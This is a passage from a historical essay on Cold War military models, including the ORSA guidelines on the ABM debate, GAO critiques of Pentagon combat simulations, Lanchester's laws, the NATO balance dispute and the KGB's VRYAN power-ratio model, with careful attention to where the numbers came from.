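Those dissenters were five of the thirteen members of the society's council. They believed that a professional society should not act as a court judging the conduct of individuals. Two of the eight who voted to publish had helped write the report. Saul Gass, a member since 1954, complained that the committee had written "the rules for a game that has already been played." Philip Morse, the society's first president, objected to criticizing outsiders by name and feared the public would think the society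 favored the military. Soon afterwards Donald Rumsfeld, then an adviser to Nixon, congratulated the society's president on "a magnificent service" and regretted that the weekly magazines had not covered the report.

Another member, Paul Gottfried, made a good case for the inquiry. He argued that scientists who rely on their professional reputation before Congress should expect their peers to check their work, because nobody referees newspapers or hearing transcripts. That justifies reviewing everyone's testimony, but this committee concentrated on issues that one side's leading witness had chosen. Even if every finding was correct, readers could not tell which side had handled the evidence worse. Howard Margolis, an analyst who had written a long study of the debate, thought Rathjens had overstated his case but called much of the criticism trivial. One alleged error, misreading a chart, had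 not affected the estimate Rathjens gave the Senate.

### Arithmetic and judgment

The committee did settle some matters. Anyone with the inputs can redo the survival calculation, and a reader with both sets of testimony can check whether one witness described the other's assumptions correctly. According to the GAO's later account, the committee traced the contradictory conclusions to different assumptions about enemy capabilities, warhead yields and target vulnerability, and found that these differences had not been evident during the debate. This finding was useful because senators who had heard 5 percent and 25 percent could easily have blamed an arithmetic error.

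The guidelines dealt mainly with this kind of failure. Analysts were to report their key assumptions, the inaccuracies in their data, and how much the findings would change under realistic alternatives. They were also to explain what a study had left out and prepare a full technical report that other specialists could examine. If both witnesses had followed these rules, the Senate would have seen that their results differed because of a few guesses about Soviet missiles, though it would still have had to decide which guesses to believe.

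The committee's conclusions were weaker where they went beyond arithmetic and disclosure. La Vallee supported the inquiry but thought the committee should not have ruled on whether retargeting was feasible. He and Garwin both objected to its proposed rule for future debates, which would require supporters of the ABM to show that it was desirable in one reasonable set of future circumstances, and opponents to show that it was undesirable in every such set. Garwin compared the decision to buying car insurance, which is worth having in some possible futures, but whether to buy it depends on the price and on how likely those futures are. La Vallee observed that regulators who applied such a rule would approve any drug that helped one kind of patient.

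Morse doubted that such calculations deserved so much attention. He had directed the US Navy's operations research in the Second World War, when weapons usually performed about a third as well in battle as their designers had predicted. Until analysts had combat data, their predictions could be wrong by up to a factor of ten. In peacetime they had no such data, so Morse thought it unscientific to argue over errors of 5 or 25 percent. "Strategy is still an art, not a science," he wrote, and he preferred to trust people with long experience of evaluating weapons.

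If his rule of thumb cuts rp to a third of 0.8, the formula predicts that more than half of the silos survive two warheads each. But the same discount would apply to Safeguard's interceptors, and a factor learned from the weapons of the 1940s may not fit the missiles of the 1970s. Foster and Rathjens also both had a great deal of experience and still disagreed.

Panofsky also pointed out that deterrence depended on the survival rate that Soviet leaders would calculate before deciding whether to attack. They could not be sure how reliable their own missiles were, so he expected them to be cautious and assume low reliability. Cautious American planners would assume high reliability for the same missiles, so the two sides could use the formula correctly and get very different answers. Better data on missiles could not have solved this problem, because an auditor in Washington could not know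 how cautious the Soviet leaders would be.

Later evidence tested only some of the inputs, and because no attack ever came, nobody learned the true survival rate. In late 1971 the Federation of American Scientists wrote that nobody had yet confirmed a Soviet test of independently guided warheads, and Rathjens raised his estimate of Minuteman's chances of survival. The first Safeguard site became fully operational in September 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it.

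In *The ORSA Guidelines Report*, Machol (1982), the society's president during the affair, still considered the Senate debate beneficial because it was the first time the technological arguments about such a weapon had been fully explored in public. That openness also allowed outsiders to find the disputed inputs, a level of scrutiny most military models never received.

### The GAO's survey of 1973

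The GAO's *Advantages And Limitations Of Computer Simulation In Decision Making*, published in May 1973, examined how the Pentagon handled its models when no rival expert was there to object. The GAO identified about 450 active models, sent questionnaires about 135 of them and received 132 replies. The replies almost certainly covered the same 132 models that Shubik and Brewer had classified. The GAO deliberately favored large and frequently used models in its sample. Building a model took eighteen months on average and cost about $277,000.

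For about a third of the models, nobody had independently checked the input data. Respondents said that 81 percent of the models used considerably uncertain data, yet 49 percent had never undergone sensitivity analysis and 45 percent had not been reviewed by independent professionals. These answers came from the people who sponsored, built and used the models, so the true figures may have been worse. An Army committee had complained in 1971 that people used some complex models as "black boxes" without checking whether the models suited the purpose.

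The GAO also described a dispute much like the one over Minuteman. The Navy and a contractor had each compared the Condor missile, then still in development, with a competing weapon already in service, which the contractor had helped to develop. The two studies used the same basic data and similar methods but reached opposite conclusions because they assumed different targets, enemy defenses, attacking aircraft and tactics. Officials would have needed a list of assumptions from both studies to find the disagreement. Checking the input data, the safeguard missing from a third of the models, would not have revealed it.

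The GAO therefore recommended that the Pentagon formally adopt reporting guidelines similar to the society's and require periodic independent reviews of its models. It cited the ABM debate as an example of the confusion that follows when analysts don't state their assumptions clearly. The guidelines were easier to accept than the inquiry that had produced them. In *Preface to the Discussion of the ORSA Guidelines*, Churchman (1972) had already proposed that another professional society, the Institute of Management Sciences, discuss the guidelines but not the dispute.

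In a letter dated March 20, 1973, the Pentagon endorsed the general principles but said that its existing directives and manuals were adequate and that further reporting requirements were unnecessary. It had some evidence of good practice. When the Army used a simulation to justify a new system for directing artillery fire, the office of the secretary of defense had told it that a predicted advantage must be large enough to outweigh the simulation's imprecision. By that standard, a small difference between two survival rates would not justify buying a missile defense. But the survey suggested that such checks depended on who read the study. About half of the models had not undergone sensitivity analysis, so the existing rules were either being ignored or inadequate because they did not require it.

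The GAO kept both recommendations in its final report and advised Congress to ask about the assumptions behind the weapons it was asked to fund. The GAO returned to the problem in 1980, when it critiqued the models used in defense decisions, and again in 1987.

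## Models of a war in Europe and the origins of their numbers

In its 1980 report, the GAO concentrated on theater models, programs that simulate a whole war on land and in the air, usually between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. The Army used one of these models, CEM, to help decide how many soldiers it needed, how much ammunition to store and how many replacement tanks to keep.

The Senate's witnesses in 1969 had argued about a kind of attack that had never happened. Planners for a land war in Europe seemed to have more evidence to work with, because armies had fought there within living memory and left records of how fast they advanced and how many men they lost. A single run of IDAGAM, the theater model used by the Joint Chiefs' staff, needed about 40,000 inputs, many of which could in principle come from historical records.

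### One day of the war

A theater model divides the front into sectors, each usually holding a division or a corps on either side. In an aggregated model such as IDAGAM, every type of weapon has a score, and the program adds up the scores of each force's weapons to get its firepower index. It then divides the attacker's index by the defender's to get the force ratio. The program uses this ratio and a few other conditions, such as whether the defenders have prepared their positions, to calculate each side's losses for the day and how far the front line moves. It then updates both forces and starts the next day.

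If an attacker has a 3 to 1 advantage against a prepared defense, IDAGAM's casualty curves give a day's losses of 1.3 percent for the attacker and 2.1 percent for the defender. If neither side receives reinforcements and firepower falls in proportion to casualties, the attacker's advantage grows slightly by the next morning, to about 3.02 to 1. The program repeats the calculation for as many days as the user wants.

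The curves came from 37 engagements, of which 15 were on the Pacific island of Okinawa, 11 in Korea, nine in Italy and two in France. Only the two in France took place in the kind of country where NATO expected to fight.

The index also discards information that buyers of weapons need. If a tank force's score fell by a third after a day's fighting, analysts couldn't tell from the score whether the force had lost its light tanks or its heavy ones. They had to supply a rule for dividing the losses between types, and that rule affected which tanks the Army would plan to replace. The fourth model the GAO examined, VECTOR-2, didn't need the index because it tracked individual weapon types, updating the battle every 30 seconds, but it required more than 212,000 inputs.

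### How 52 advances became 720 speeds

The models used tables to set how fast the front line moved. Analysts at the Research Analysis Corporation, an Army contractor, traced the history of these tables in 1972, and the GAO reprinted an abridged version.

It began in 1954 with papers by two officers. Colonel A. D. Hulse examined 20 advances by American armored forces in Italy, France, Belgium and Germany, and noted that German aircraft had barely interfered with them. Lieutenant Colonel N. W. Parsons examined 32 attacks by infantry battalions, mostly in Western Europe. He needed records of where and when each attack started and when it reached its objective. He therefore left out the many attacks that had failed, although the same units had made them on similar ground. The successful attacks advanced at between 13.4 and 1,760 yards an hour.

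The two officers used these cases to propose ranges of speed for five kinds of terrain and five degrees of enemy resistance, from none to "very heavy". They added force ratios in parentheses and called them rough and approximate. Heavy resistance, for example, corresponded to about three attackers for each defender. Hulse's table was meant for map exercises.

Other organizations then revised the tables:

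- In 1957 an Army command made the force ratios the main headings and put the verbal descriptions in parentheses. It also converted Hulse's miles per day into yards per hour by assuming a 14-hour day.
- In 1958 the same command cut the terrain types from five to three, which left 30 ranges. It dropped the daily figures without mentioning the 14-hour assumption, and replaced "battalions" with "units".
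- In 1959–60 the Army War College separated the defender's posture from the force ratio. With six postures, ten ratios, six terrain types and two kinds of attacker, its table needed 720 entries. The college fixed a few limiting values from the older ranges and filled in the rest mostly by linear interpolation, giving one exact speed per entry. It cited no sources.
- In 1963 the Research Analysis Corporation's manual for a war game called Quick Game turned the hourly speeds into miles per day for whole divisions. Its author believed that the War College's figures already described divisions.

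That last conversion required the number of hours a day a force actually moves, which the author took from an analysis of the Korean War that covered only two campaigns and survived in one analyst's unpublished notes. The resulting table gave the hours to one decimal place. An attacker with a 3 to 1 advantage moved for 5.8 hours a day against a prepared position and 20.1 hours against a routed enemy. The 1972 historians remarked that such a table presumes "an orderliness that is not evident in historical records".

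The entry for tanks attacking across open country against heavy resistance shows the effect of these changes. The GAO's appendix does not give the War College's exact speed, so the last row uses the 1958 range with the 5.8-hour day.

| Year | What the entry described | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Armored battalions, heavy resistance (roughly 3 to 1) | 6–12 miles a day |
| 1957 | Armored battalions, 3 to 1 (heavy resistance) | 6–12 miles a day, or about 750–1,500 yards an hour |
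| 1958 | Armored "units", 3 to 1 | About 750–1,500 yards an hour |
| 1959–60 | Armored forces, 3 to 1, a separate entry for each posture | One exact speed in yards an hour |
| 1963 | Armored divisions, 3 to 1, prepared position | About 2.5–5 miles a day |

The tanks' daily speed fell by more than half because one handbook had used a 14-hour day and a later manual used 5.8 hours. The lower figure could be more accurate, since a division may well advance more slowly than its leading battalion, but the author did not choose it for that reason.

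The manual's author also multiplied each speed by the attack's chance of success. This was a sensible response to the missing failures if there was good evidence for the chances, but it turned the speeds in the table into averages. If an attack has an even chance of gaining ten miles or none, the table gives five miles, a result that never happens. In a game that uses these averages, the defender always loses a little ground and never collapses.

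By 1969 a computerized Quick Game, renamed ATLAS, was part of a system for planning the Army's forces. In ATLAS and a model derived from it in 1971, a mathematical mistake made air strikes in support of ground troops cancel out, so they had no effect on who won. Reviewers found this only in 1973. A simple sensitivity analysis would have exposed the mistake, because doubling the number of aircraft would have changed nothing. The same test would not have revealed that a speed for battalions had come to be used for divisions.

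In 1973 the analyst Leonard Wainstein examined the two 1954 papers and called them rough, hasty efforts that others had used far beyond their intended purpose. Better research was slow to follow. The GAO cited three- to fivefold differences between the rates of advance that NATO countries used, enough to turn a ten-day retreat into one lasting a month or more. The Army analyst Helmbold went back to the historical record in *Rates of Advance in Historical Land Combat Operations* (1990). Yet according to the Dupuy Institute's *Advance Rates in Combat* (2023), operations researchers have still not studied the subject systematically. The institute thinks the best-developed material came from the military historian Trevor Dupuy, though it acknowledges that his factors, too, rested on professional judgment.

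### Lanchester's laws

Modelers who distrusted casualty curves could calculate losses from a theory instead. The best-known theory came from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who described combat with two pairs of equations in 1914.

The linear law applies when soldiers fire into an area without knowing whether they have hit anyone. A larger force fires more shots, but it also gives the enemy more targets. The square law applies when soldiers aim at individual targets and switch to a new one after each kill. The larger force can then concentrate its fire on the enemy's survivors, so its advantage grows as the battle goes on. If R₀ and B₀ are the starting numbers of the red and blue forces, R and B are the survivors, and E is how many times as effective each blue weapon is as each red one, then:

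linear law: R₀ − R = E × (B₀ − B)

square law: R₀² − R² = E × (B₀² − B²)

The GAO applied both laws to a battle in which 20 NATO tanks fight 60 Warsaw Pact tanks until one side has none left. The sides break even if both reach zero together. If E is the effectiveness of a NATO tank relative to a Warsaw Pact tank, breaking even under the linear law requires 60 = E × 20, so each NATO tank must be three times as effective as its opponent. Under the square law it requires 3,600 = E × 400, so each must be nine times as effective.

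A government choosing between a few excellent tanks and many ordinary ones therefore needs to know which law applies. If the NATO tank is four times as effective, the linear law predicts that NATO wins with five tanks left, but the square law predicts that NATO loses all 20 and the Pact keeps about 45. For missiles fired at attacking aircraft, the Pentagon's CEM model used the linear law, while LULEJIAN, the model used by the defense secretary's analysts, approximated the square law. When the GAO considered which was correct, it wrote, "To be candid, we do not know."

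The theory did have one famous success. In 1954 J. H. Engel used it to calculate the number of American troops surviving on each day of the 36-day battle for Iwo Jima, and the results closely matched the records. Engel called the article "A Verification of Lanchester's Law" but later warned against concluding that it had validated the theory. His caution was justified, because Iwo Jima was a single battle on a small island and a close fit to it cannot replace an out-of-sample test.

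The GAO found that many other studies contradicted Engel's result. Researchers had tested the theory against land battles from 1618 to 1905, the American Civil War and 60 engagements from the Second World War. The GAO thought the theory sound for two uniform forces on a level field, but not for a mixture of tanks, infantry and artillery fighting over hills and through smoke. Nearly a decade later, Hartley and Kruse argued in *Historical Support for a Mixed Law Lanchestrian Attrition Model* (1989) that the historical data favored a blend of the two laws.

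Critics often used "Lanchester model" as a term of abuse for theater models in general. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, considered this misleading. They thought the critics were really objecting that most theater models presented war as a series of head-on battles fought to the bitter end and neglected maneuver, the movement of forces to gain a better position.

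### When a side stops fighting

Real battles seldom last until one side has no one left, so modelers used breakpoints, the casualty percentages at which an attacker gives up or a defender withdraws. The model's user supplied these percentages.

A small change in a breakpoint can reverse the outcome of a simulated battle. In IDAGAM, when the attacker has a 3 to 1 advantage, it loses 1.3 percent of its force a day and the defender loses 2.1 percent. If those losses stay the same share of each side's original strength, a defender that withdraws after losing 20 percent holds for about nine and a half days. An attacker that stops at 12 percent gives up shortly before then, and the defense succeeds. An attacker that stops at 13 percent lasts until the tenth day and wins. These breakpoints are invented for illustration, but the GAO warned that a marginal change in just one could drastically alter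 what a model seemed to imply for policy.

The idea of a fixed breaking point conflicted with the evidence, so more research on the right percentage might not have helped. Dorothy Clark studied infantry battalions and concluded in 1954 that combat data did not support the claim that a unit becomes ineffective at a specific level of casualties. Helmbold, then at RAND, compared the breakpoint hypothesis with records of how battles had ended and reported in 1971 that the two disagreed in several essential respects. The hypothesis gave programs a rule for ending battles based on casualties, which are easy to count, and the GAO called it a mathematical convenience.

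CEM had a similar weakness in a constant called the k-factor, which largely determined the losses it calculated. Analysts solved the equations for the value that reproduced the losses in a war game, a field experiment or a more detailed model. The k-factor therefore reflected the tactics and weapons of that earlier exercise, but the Army had no record of which values it had used or which exercises they came from.

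### Stockfisch's critique

The economist Jacob Stockfisch had already described this pattern for the Air Force in a RAND report whose main title the GAO later reused (Stockfisch, 1975). He found the firepower index unsound in both concept and data. To add up a force's weapons, somebody must decide how many rifles equal a tank, and nobody knew nearly enough about war to do that properly. The data on what shells and bullets do to their targets were uncertain, and there were hardly any results from realistic trials.

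Stockfisch also saw how people came to trust weak numbers. One organization could take another's untested model results as fact and feed them into its own model. Measurements made for one purpose were also used for another. He blamed the officials who asked for studies as well as the analysts, because the officials created the incentives.

Stockfisch's remedy began with asking where a number came from. Is it a physical measurement or the output of a model? If it came from a model, has anyone tested that model independently? If it came from people's opinions, who were they, and what was their experience? A reader who asked these questions about the rates-of-advance tables would probably have traced the figures back to battalions in 1944 and found the errors. But the reader still would not have known the correct speed for a division, so Stockfisch also wanted the Pentagon to move talented people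 from building models to studying past wars and running field trials.

The GAO used an example from the Second World War to show what such work could achieve. Britain had put anti-aircraft guns on merchant ships in the Mediterranean. Attackers sank 10 percent of the protected ships they went after, compared with 25 percent of the unprotected ones, apparently because the guns spoiled the pilots' aim. But the crews shot down only about 4 percent of the attacking aircraft, so the results of a model that scored the guns by aircraft destroyed would have supported removing them.

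Anger (1981), an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, was more pessimistic. In *What Good Are Warfare Models?*, he argued that no valid test of a warfare model exists, because there is no enemy in peacetime and nobody can control what the enemy does in wartime. He also pointed out that errors multiply. If a model multiplies five probabilities that are each 25 percent too high, the result is too high by a factor of 1.25⁵, or about three. That is close to the worst case, since independent errors partly cancel and would typically give a factor of about 1.6, but few of the choices that officials faced involved differences even that large. Anger wanted them to use models only for a crude sorting of alternatives. His claim about testing, like the GAO's about validation, is too sweeping when applied to a model's individual parts.

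### The Pentagon's reply

The Pentagon responded to a draft of the GAO's report in September 1979. It agreed that analysts should state their assumptions openly, but rejected the idea that senior officials relied heavily on particular models. "Models in themselves seldom enter into the higher echelons of decision making; studies do," it wrote. It said that a study's director decided how far to trust a model, and that details of how the model worked seldom went beyond the director. It also noted that a directive already required every study to document its models, assumptions and data.

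The GAO accepted that no single model drove a decision, and thought that groups of studies gradually built a consensus. But it used the Pentagon's account to argue for more scrutiny, because if only the director understood the model, everyone above the director was relying on that person's judgment. The Pentagon had objected that an analysis should stand on its own merits, whoever wrote it. The GAO replied that this was possible for a calculation such as an artillery shell's range, but not for a study of a squishy problem. For such studies, it wanted Congress to have access to the analyst responsible.

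The GAO's best evidence was a study of how many tanks to hold in reserve for a war. One analyst in the defense secretary's office had run LULEJIAN from beginning to end, and the results went to senior officials as an issue paper. The analyst's version of the program differed greatly from the published one, and the changes were recorded only in the analyst's personal notes. The directive had not prevented this. The officials had read a study, as the Pentagon said, but they could not have found out how the model behind it worked.

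The GAO wanted the armed services to use common models and data on central issues, so that disagreements would reflect differences in judgment rather than software. This would make arguments easier to follow, but if the shared data were wrong, every service would get the same wrong answer. The GAO therefore also asked for research into combat itself. It was particularly hopeful about a new Army training center where instruments would record mock battles between full battalions.

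### The dispute over the NATO balance

An error in a count could be as serious as an error in a model. In the 1950s, Western governments credited the Soviet Union with 160 to 175 divisions and assumed that each roughly equaled a NATO division, which implied odds of nearly 10 to 1. Alain Enthoven, who later led the Pentagon's systems analysis office, thought this belief had helped push the United States toward threatening early use of nuclear weapons. Intelligence analysts began to doubt the figure when they realized that the Warsaw Pact didn't have the money or the men to support so many full divisions.

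In the 1980s, university scholars studied the question with their own, much simpler models and published the models so that anyone could check them. The political scientist Charles Kupchan reviewed their work in *Setting Conventional Force Requirements* (1989).

Much of the argument concerned the 3 to 1 rule, an old military guideline that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to break through. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist who believed the Soviets could not win quickly in central Europe, relied on the rule. Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, had designed a model that calculated losses and the movement of the front together, without Lanchester's equations. He did not rely on the rule, and in 1988 he listed nine breakthrough battles that attackers had won with less than a 3 to 1 advantage.

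Mearsheimer answered that Epstein's data contained errors and that Epstein had ignored surprise and troop quality. He wrote that firepower scores need adjusting when one side fights better than the other. Epstein replied that Mearsheimer had not explained how to make the adjustment, what counts as a breakthrough battle or whether to include reserves. Kupchan judged that the nine battles did not clearly refute the rule, partly because its terms were so loose. Loose terms are a poor defense of a rule, because no battle can count against it if an analyst can explain any victory at 2 to 1 by deciding afterwards that the attackers were better soldiers.

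More data alone could not resolve this dispute. The Army had begun searching historical battles for numerical patterns in 1984, and its progress report, *Combat History Analysis Study Effort* (1987), expressed hope of finding them. The database behind the report held about 600 battles, but it could be used to test the rule only after both sides of the dispute had agreed which battles qualified and how to measure strength.

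Mearsheimer and Epstein were both fairly optimistic about NATO's chances, so they disagreed mainly about method. In 1988 Eliot Cohen, another political scientist, challenged the optimists more broadly and called for a better way of assessing the two alliances. Mearsheimer wrote a reply, as did Barry Posen, whose own model left the user to set the rates of loss and advance. The two replies and Cohen's answer filled about 50 pages of the journal *International Security* in the spring of 1989.

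A calculation based on figures in Kupchan's review shows how much depended on the choice of ratio. One analyst estimated that after 100 days of mobilization, the Pact would have the equivalent of about 81 American armored divisions in central Europe and NATO about 46. If NATO could hold against odds of 3 to 1 across the whole front, it needed 27 divisions and had 19 to spare, but if it could hold only against 1.5 to 1, it needed 54 and was 8 short. Changing the ratio therefore changed the requirement by 27 divisions, while the American debate was about adding or removing one or two.

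Kupchan concluded that existing models could not establish how large NATO's forces should be. Davis, a RAND analyst, had written about this uncertainty in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the NATO/Pact Central Region Balance* (1988), a paper for a study group created by Congress. Kupchan saw an advantage in the uncertainty, since an attacker who cannot predict the outcome may decide not to attack. But deterrence depended on the Soviet leaders' own calculations, as Panofsky had pointed out in 1969 about missile silos.

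## The KGB's computer estimate of the balance of power

American analysts could only guess how Soviet leaders judged the balance of power. In the spring of 1987, while RAND was developing programs that imitated those leaders, US intelligence learned that the KGB, the Soviet security and espionage service, had been using a computer model to measure the balance. The model expressed Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. It was meant to show when the Soviet Union was becoming so weak that the United States might be tempted to attack.

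Most of what is publicly known about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews. The National Security Archive (2015), a private research organization, published the review after trying for 12 years to have it declassified. The government had blacked out many of the passages that would identify the informants.

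### A score out of 100

According to the advisory board, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and put it into use in 1979. The KGB had told the Politburo, the small committee that governed the Soviet Union, that it could no longer assess the balance of power without such a model. Military and economic specialists designed a program with a database of 40,000 elements, each with its own weight. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves.

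The program fixed America's combined economic, military and political power at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. Its users thought a score of 60 would make the Soviet Union safe from an American first strike, and they wanted 70 for a comfortable margin. They would consider the Soviet Union dangerously inferior if it scored below 40. Some in the KGB had expected technological progress to raise the score, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45. The Politburo reportedly received the results monthly.

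The board did not know what the 40,000 elements were or how much each one counted, and the weights can change the score considerably. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Soviet economy is 40 percent as strong as the American one and the two countries' nuclear forces are equal. If the economy and the nuclear forces count equally, the score is (40 + 100) ÷ 2, or 70, which is the comfortable margin. If the economy counts for nine tenths of the score, the result is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 100, or 46, which is close to the danger line.

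The score could also fall without any Soviet decline. If the Soviet Union started at 60 and stayed exactly as strong while American power grew by a third, its score would drop to 45.

The designers reportedly chose the factors that the Soviets believed had decided the Second World War. Labor and raw materials matter in a war that lasts for years, but a missile strike would be over too quickly for them to affect the outcome. To deter a strike, the Soviet Union mainly needed enough missiles that would survive it and hit back, and a country with 45 percent of America's overall power might have plenty of those.

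The board used American simulations to approximate the KGB's model. In these simulations, Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives after a surprise attack. The board believed that the KGB's model would have shown the same thing. This inference is doubtful because the board had not seen the model's data, and because the simulations counted surviving warheads while the KGB's model scored the two countries' total power. Even a quarter of the 6,100 warheads, about 1,500, would be enough to make a first strike a disaster for the United States.

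The most important step in the KGB's estimate was its analysts' assumption that the United States might attack once it had decisive superiority. Because they assumed this rather than calculated it, even a perfect measure of strength could not have shown whether an attack was likely. The late 1940s provided one rough test of the assumption, since the United States alone had nuclear weapons then and did not attack. Soviet military modelers made a similar assumption. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that all their strategic models began with a NATO first strike.

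### The 40 percent threshold

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The advisory board's report goes on to claim that the Soviet Union would launch a preemptive attack within a few weeks. Reviewers removed the words introducing this claim from the public copy, so readers can't tell who made it or how that person knew.

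Other parts of the same report make weaker claims. The summary says only that the model would warn when a preemptive attack "might be justified". The main text says that the model apparently had no link to military operational plans, and that the board had no evidence that the Politburo ever made contingency plans based on the model's results. The claim of an almost automatic attack is therefore the least supported part of the account.

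The 1979 starting date, the 40,000 elements, the thresholds, the score of 45 and the monthly reports come only from this document, which often qualifies them with "reportedly". The board may have had several informants. It quotes a secret American estimate from 1988 that called the information on the program reliable and consistent. But the public can't check whether the informants had independent knowledge or were repeating one another.

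A once-secret CIA article lends some support to the general picture. It describes a KGB assessment of world trends from early 1981 as "more of a storm warning than a hurricane alert". The KGB had prepared that assessment with a computer program developed several years earlier, which fits the board's account of when the model came into use but does not confirm any of the numbers.

### The search for signs of attack

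In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new American administration was actively preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. He made finding evidence of such preparations the KGB's top priority. The KGB called this effort RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The advisory board used a longer form of the name, VRYAN, for both the computer model and the intelligence gathering, so it is hard to tell how closely the two were connected.

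Andropov gave a new KGB institute until November 1981 to send its first instructions to officers abroad, and some of those officers thought the instructions were poor because they had been rushed. The KGB wanted to know about the president's airborne headquarters, the flow of gold on Wall Street and the movement of rare paintings. It told its London office to watch banks, post offices and slaughterhouses. The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), found further warning signs listed in an East German file, including unusually full parking lots at government buildings and museums closing to evacuate their collections.

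In March 1984 the chief of the London office ordered a report on a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, a military base in England. The information came from a British newspaper, but it reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". That same month a junior officer sent an urgent message after listening to a BBC report about cruise missiles. London also reported a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on the list, and Moscow praised the report as especially interesting.

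A blood drive is evidence of a coming war only if such drives are more common before wars than at other times, and Moscow could not judge that from the London report. KGB reports also usually left out their sources, so analysts at headquarters could mistake a newspaper story for secret intelligence. Stockfisch's questions about where a number came from would have been as useful in Moscow as in the Pentagon.

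The advisory board called the result "a self-reinforcing cycle". Worried leaders asked for more reports, which seemed to confirm the danger and so justified asking for still more. In early 1984 the KGB assigned 50 officers to a new section that processed the information.

One of Moscow's rules could have weakened the cycle. From February 1983, offices in NATO countries had to report every two weeks even if they had learned nothing new. A long series of empty reports would have shown headquarters what normal life in the West looked like. But the London office often failed to send them. Its officers had grown skeptical, though they still forwarded whatever seemed to match the list. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was wrong to believe the United States was preparing for war.

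It is unclear whether these reports affected the score. The board says that even trivial public information entered the database, but a blood drive could hardly change the ratio between two countries' total power. The reports may instead have alarmed the people who read them at headquarters without changing the score. Evidence for the cycle also comes largely from London, where Oleg Gordievsky was a KGB officer secretly working for Britain. He knew what his office sent and which instructions came back, but he could not observe the Politburo's reaction. Miles quotes Gordievsky's later statement that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the warning system seriously.

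### The dispute over Soviet fear

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put some of its air forces in East Germany and Poland on alert. American analysts examined this and other Soviet measures in a special intelligence estimate of May 1984. They concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict" and attributed the public talk of war largely to propaganda. One of their main reasons was that they had not seen the Soviet armed forces as a whole preparing for war.

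The advisory board thought this judgment far too confident, because the analysts knew little about how the Soviet leadership made decisions. It wanted such estimates to present several explanations and give each one separate weights for its likelihood and for the harm that could follow from wrongly rejecting it. By that standard, even analysts who thought Soviet fear was probably fake should have warned the president about it, since a frightened opponent might attack first. This is a good argument about how to write estimates, but it does not show that the fear was real. The 1984 analysts also wrote three years before Washington learned of the KGB's model, so their conclusion is not evidence for or against the model's influence.

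The board believed that key Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of a surprise attack. Benjamin Fischer, in a study published by the CIA (1997), also considered this closer to the truth than the view that the scare was disinformation. Nate Jones of the National Security Archive has argued the same from declassified documents.

The board was less certain how much the model contributed to that fear. It said the leaders' reliance on the model was "probably" a major factor in how they saw the danger of an attack, and it suspected that a numerical answer appealed to them because almost all had trained as engineers. But it acknowledged that the model's effect on the Politburo's thinking was "not clear".

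Miles concluded from East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records that RYAN was still a research project in 1983. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's foreign intelligence chief told the East Germans that the fundamental decisions about the project "have yet to be taken". The KGB and its allies settled the final list of 292 indicators only in 1986. East German intelligence doubted that computers would help, given its past failures with them, and its head of foreign espionage, Markus Wolf, called RYAN a "burdensome waste of time".

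This seems to contradict the board's claim that the model had been running since 1979, but the two accounts may describe different programs. The files that Miles quotes concern a system that would use a list of signs to detect preparations for an attack. The board describes an index of national power, which could have worked for years while the detection system remained unfinished. If so, Miles's evidence weakens the claim that RYAN's computers sounded an alarm in 1983, but doesn't settle whether the Politburo was reading a monthly score. In War on the Rocks (2021), Miles answered several recent writers on the war scare, one of whom had blamed computer models for bringing the superpowers close to accidental nuclear war.

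Miles also found that the Politburo's first two meetings after Able Archer dealt mainly with domestic matters. Several former Soviet officials denied that anyone had expected an attack, although they had reason to play down any panic. He also argues that the Soviet alert ended on November 9, just as the exercise moved on to simulated nuclear strikes, when frightened commanders would have been least likely to relax. But the board dates the return to normal to November 11, the last day of the exercise.

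Andropov warned the KGB conference of a possible first strike, but two months later he told the head of East Germany's secret police that the United States was preparing for war but "not willing to start a war". He expected the Americans to use military superiority to force concessions. If Andropov believed this, he could have taken a score of 45 very seriously without expecting a missile attack. Miles's records show that the Warsaw Pact's defense ministers shared his concern and spent their meeting in late 1983 discussing how the West was pulling ahead. The model may have strengthened that worry or merely expressed it as a number.

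Soviet officers could also reject a computer's output. On September 26, 1983, a satellite warning system reported a mass launch of American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted his decision at once. But a sudden alarm from a year-old system is easier to distrust than a monthly figure that matches what people already believe.

The timing of events offers a rough test of the score's influence. In 1984 it stood only five points above the critical line, so if it had been driving Soviet policy, the alarm should have lasted. Soviet forces held an exceptionally large rehearsal for nuclear war that spring. By the middle of the year, however, KGB officers felt that the demand for signs of an attack was becoming a ritual, and in November the Soviet leader, Konstantin Chernenko, agreed to resume arms talks. When a KGB officer from London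 visited Moscow in January 1985 and brought up the search for signs of an attack, a senior colleague replied with "a strong Russian expletive". Either the leaders grew calmer even though the score was still near the critical line, or the score recovered later in 1984. The monthly reports would show which, but the KGB has never given researchers general access to its archives.

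## RAND's automated American and Soviet decision-makers

In April 1980, RAND began work that grew into the Rand Strategy Assessment Center, which built a war game that could run without human players. One program imitated Soviet leaders and another imitated American leaders, each making its side's decisions in crises that could end in general nuclear war.

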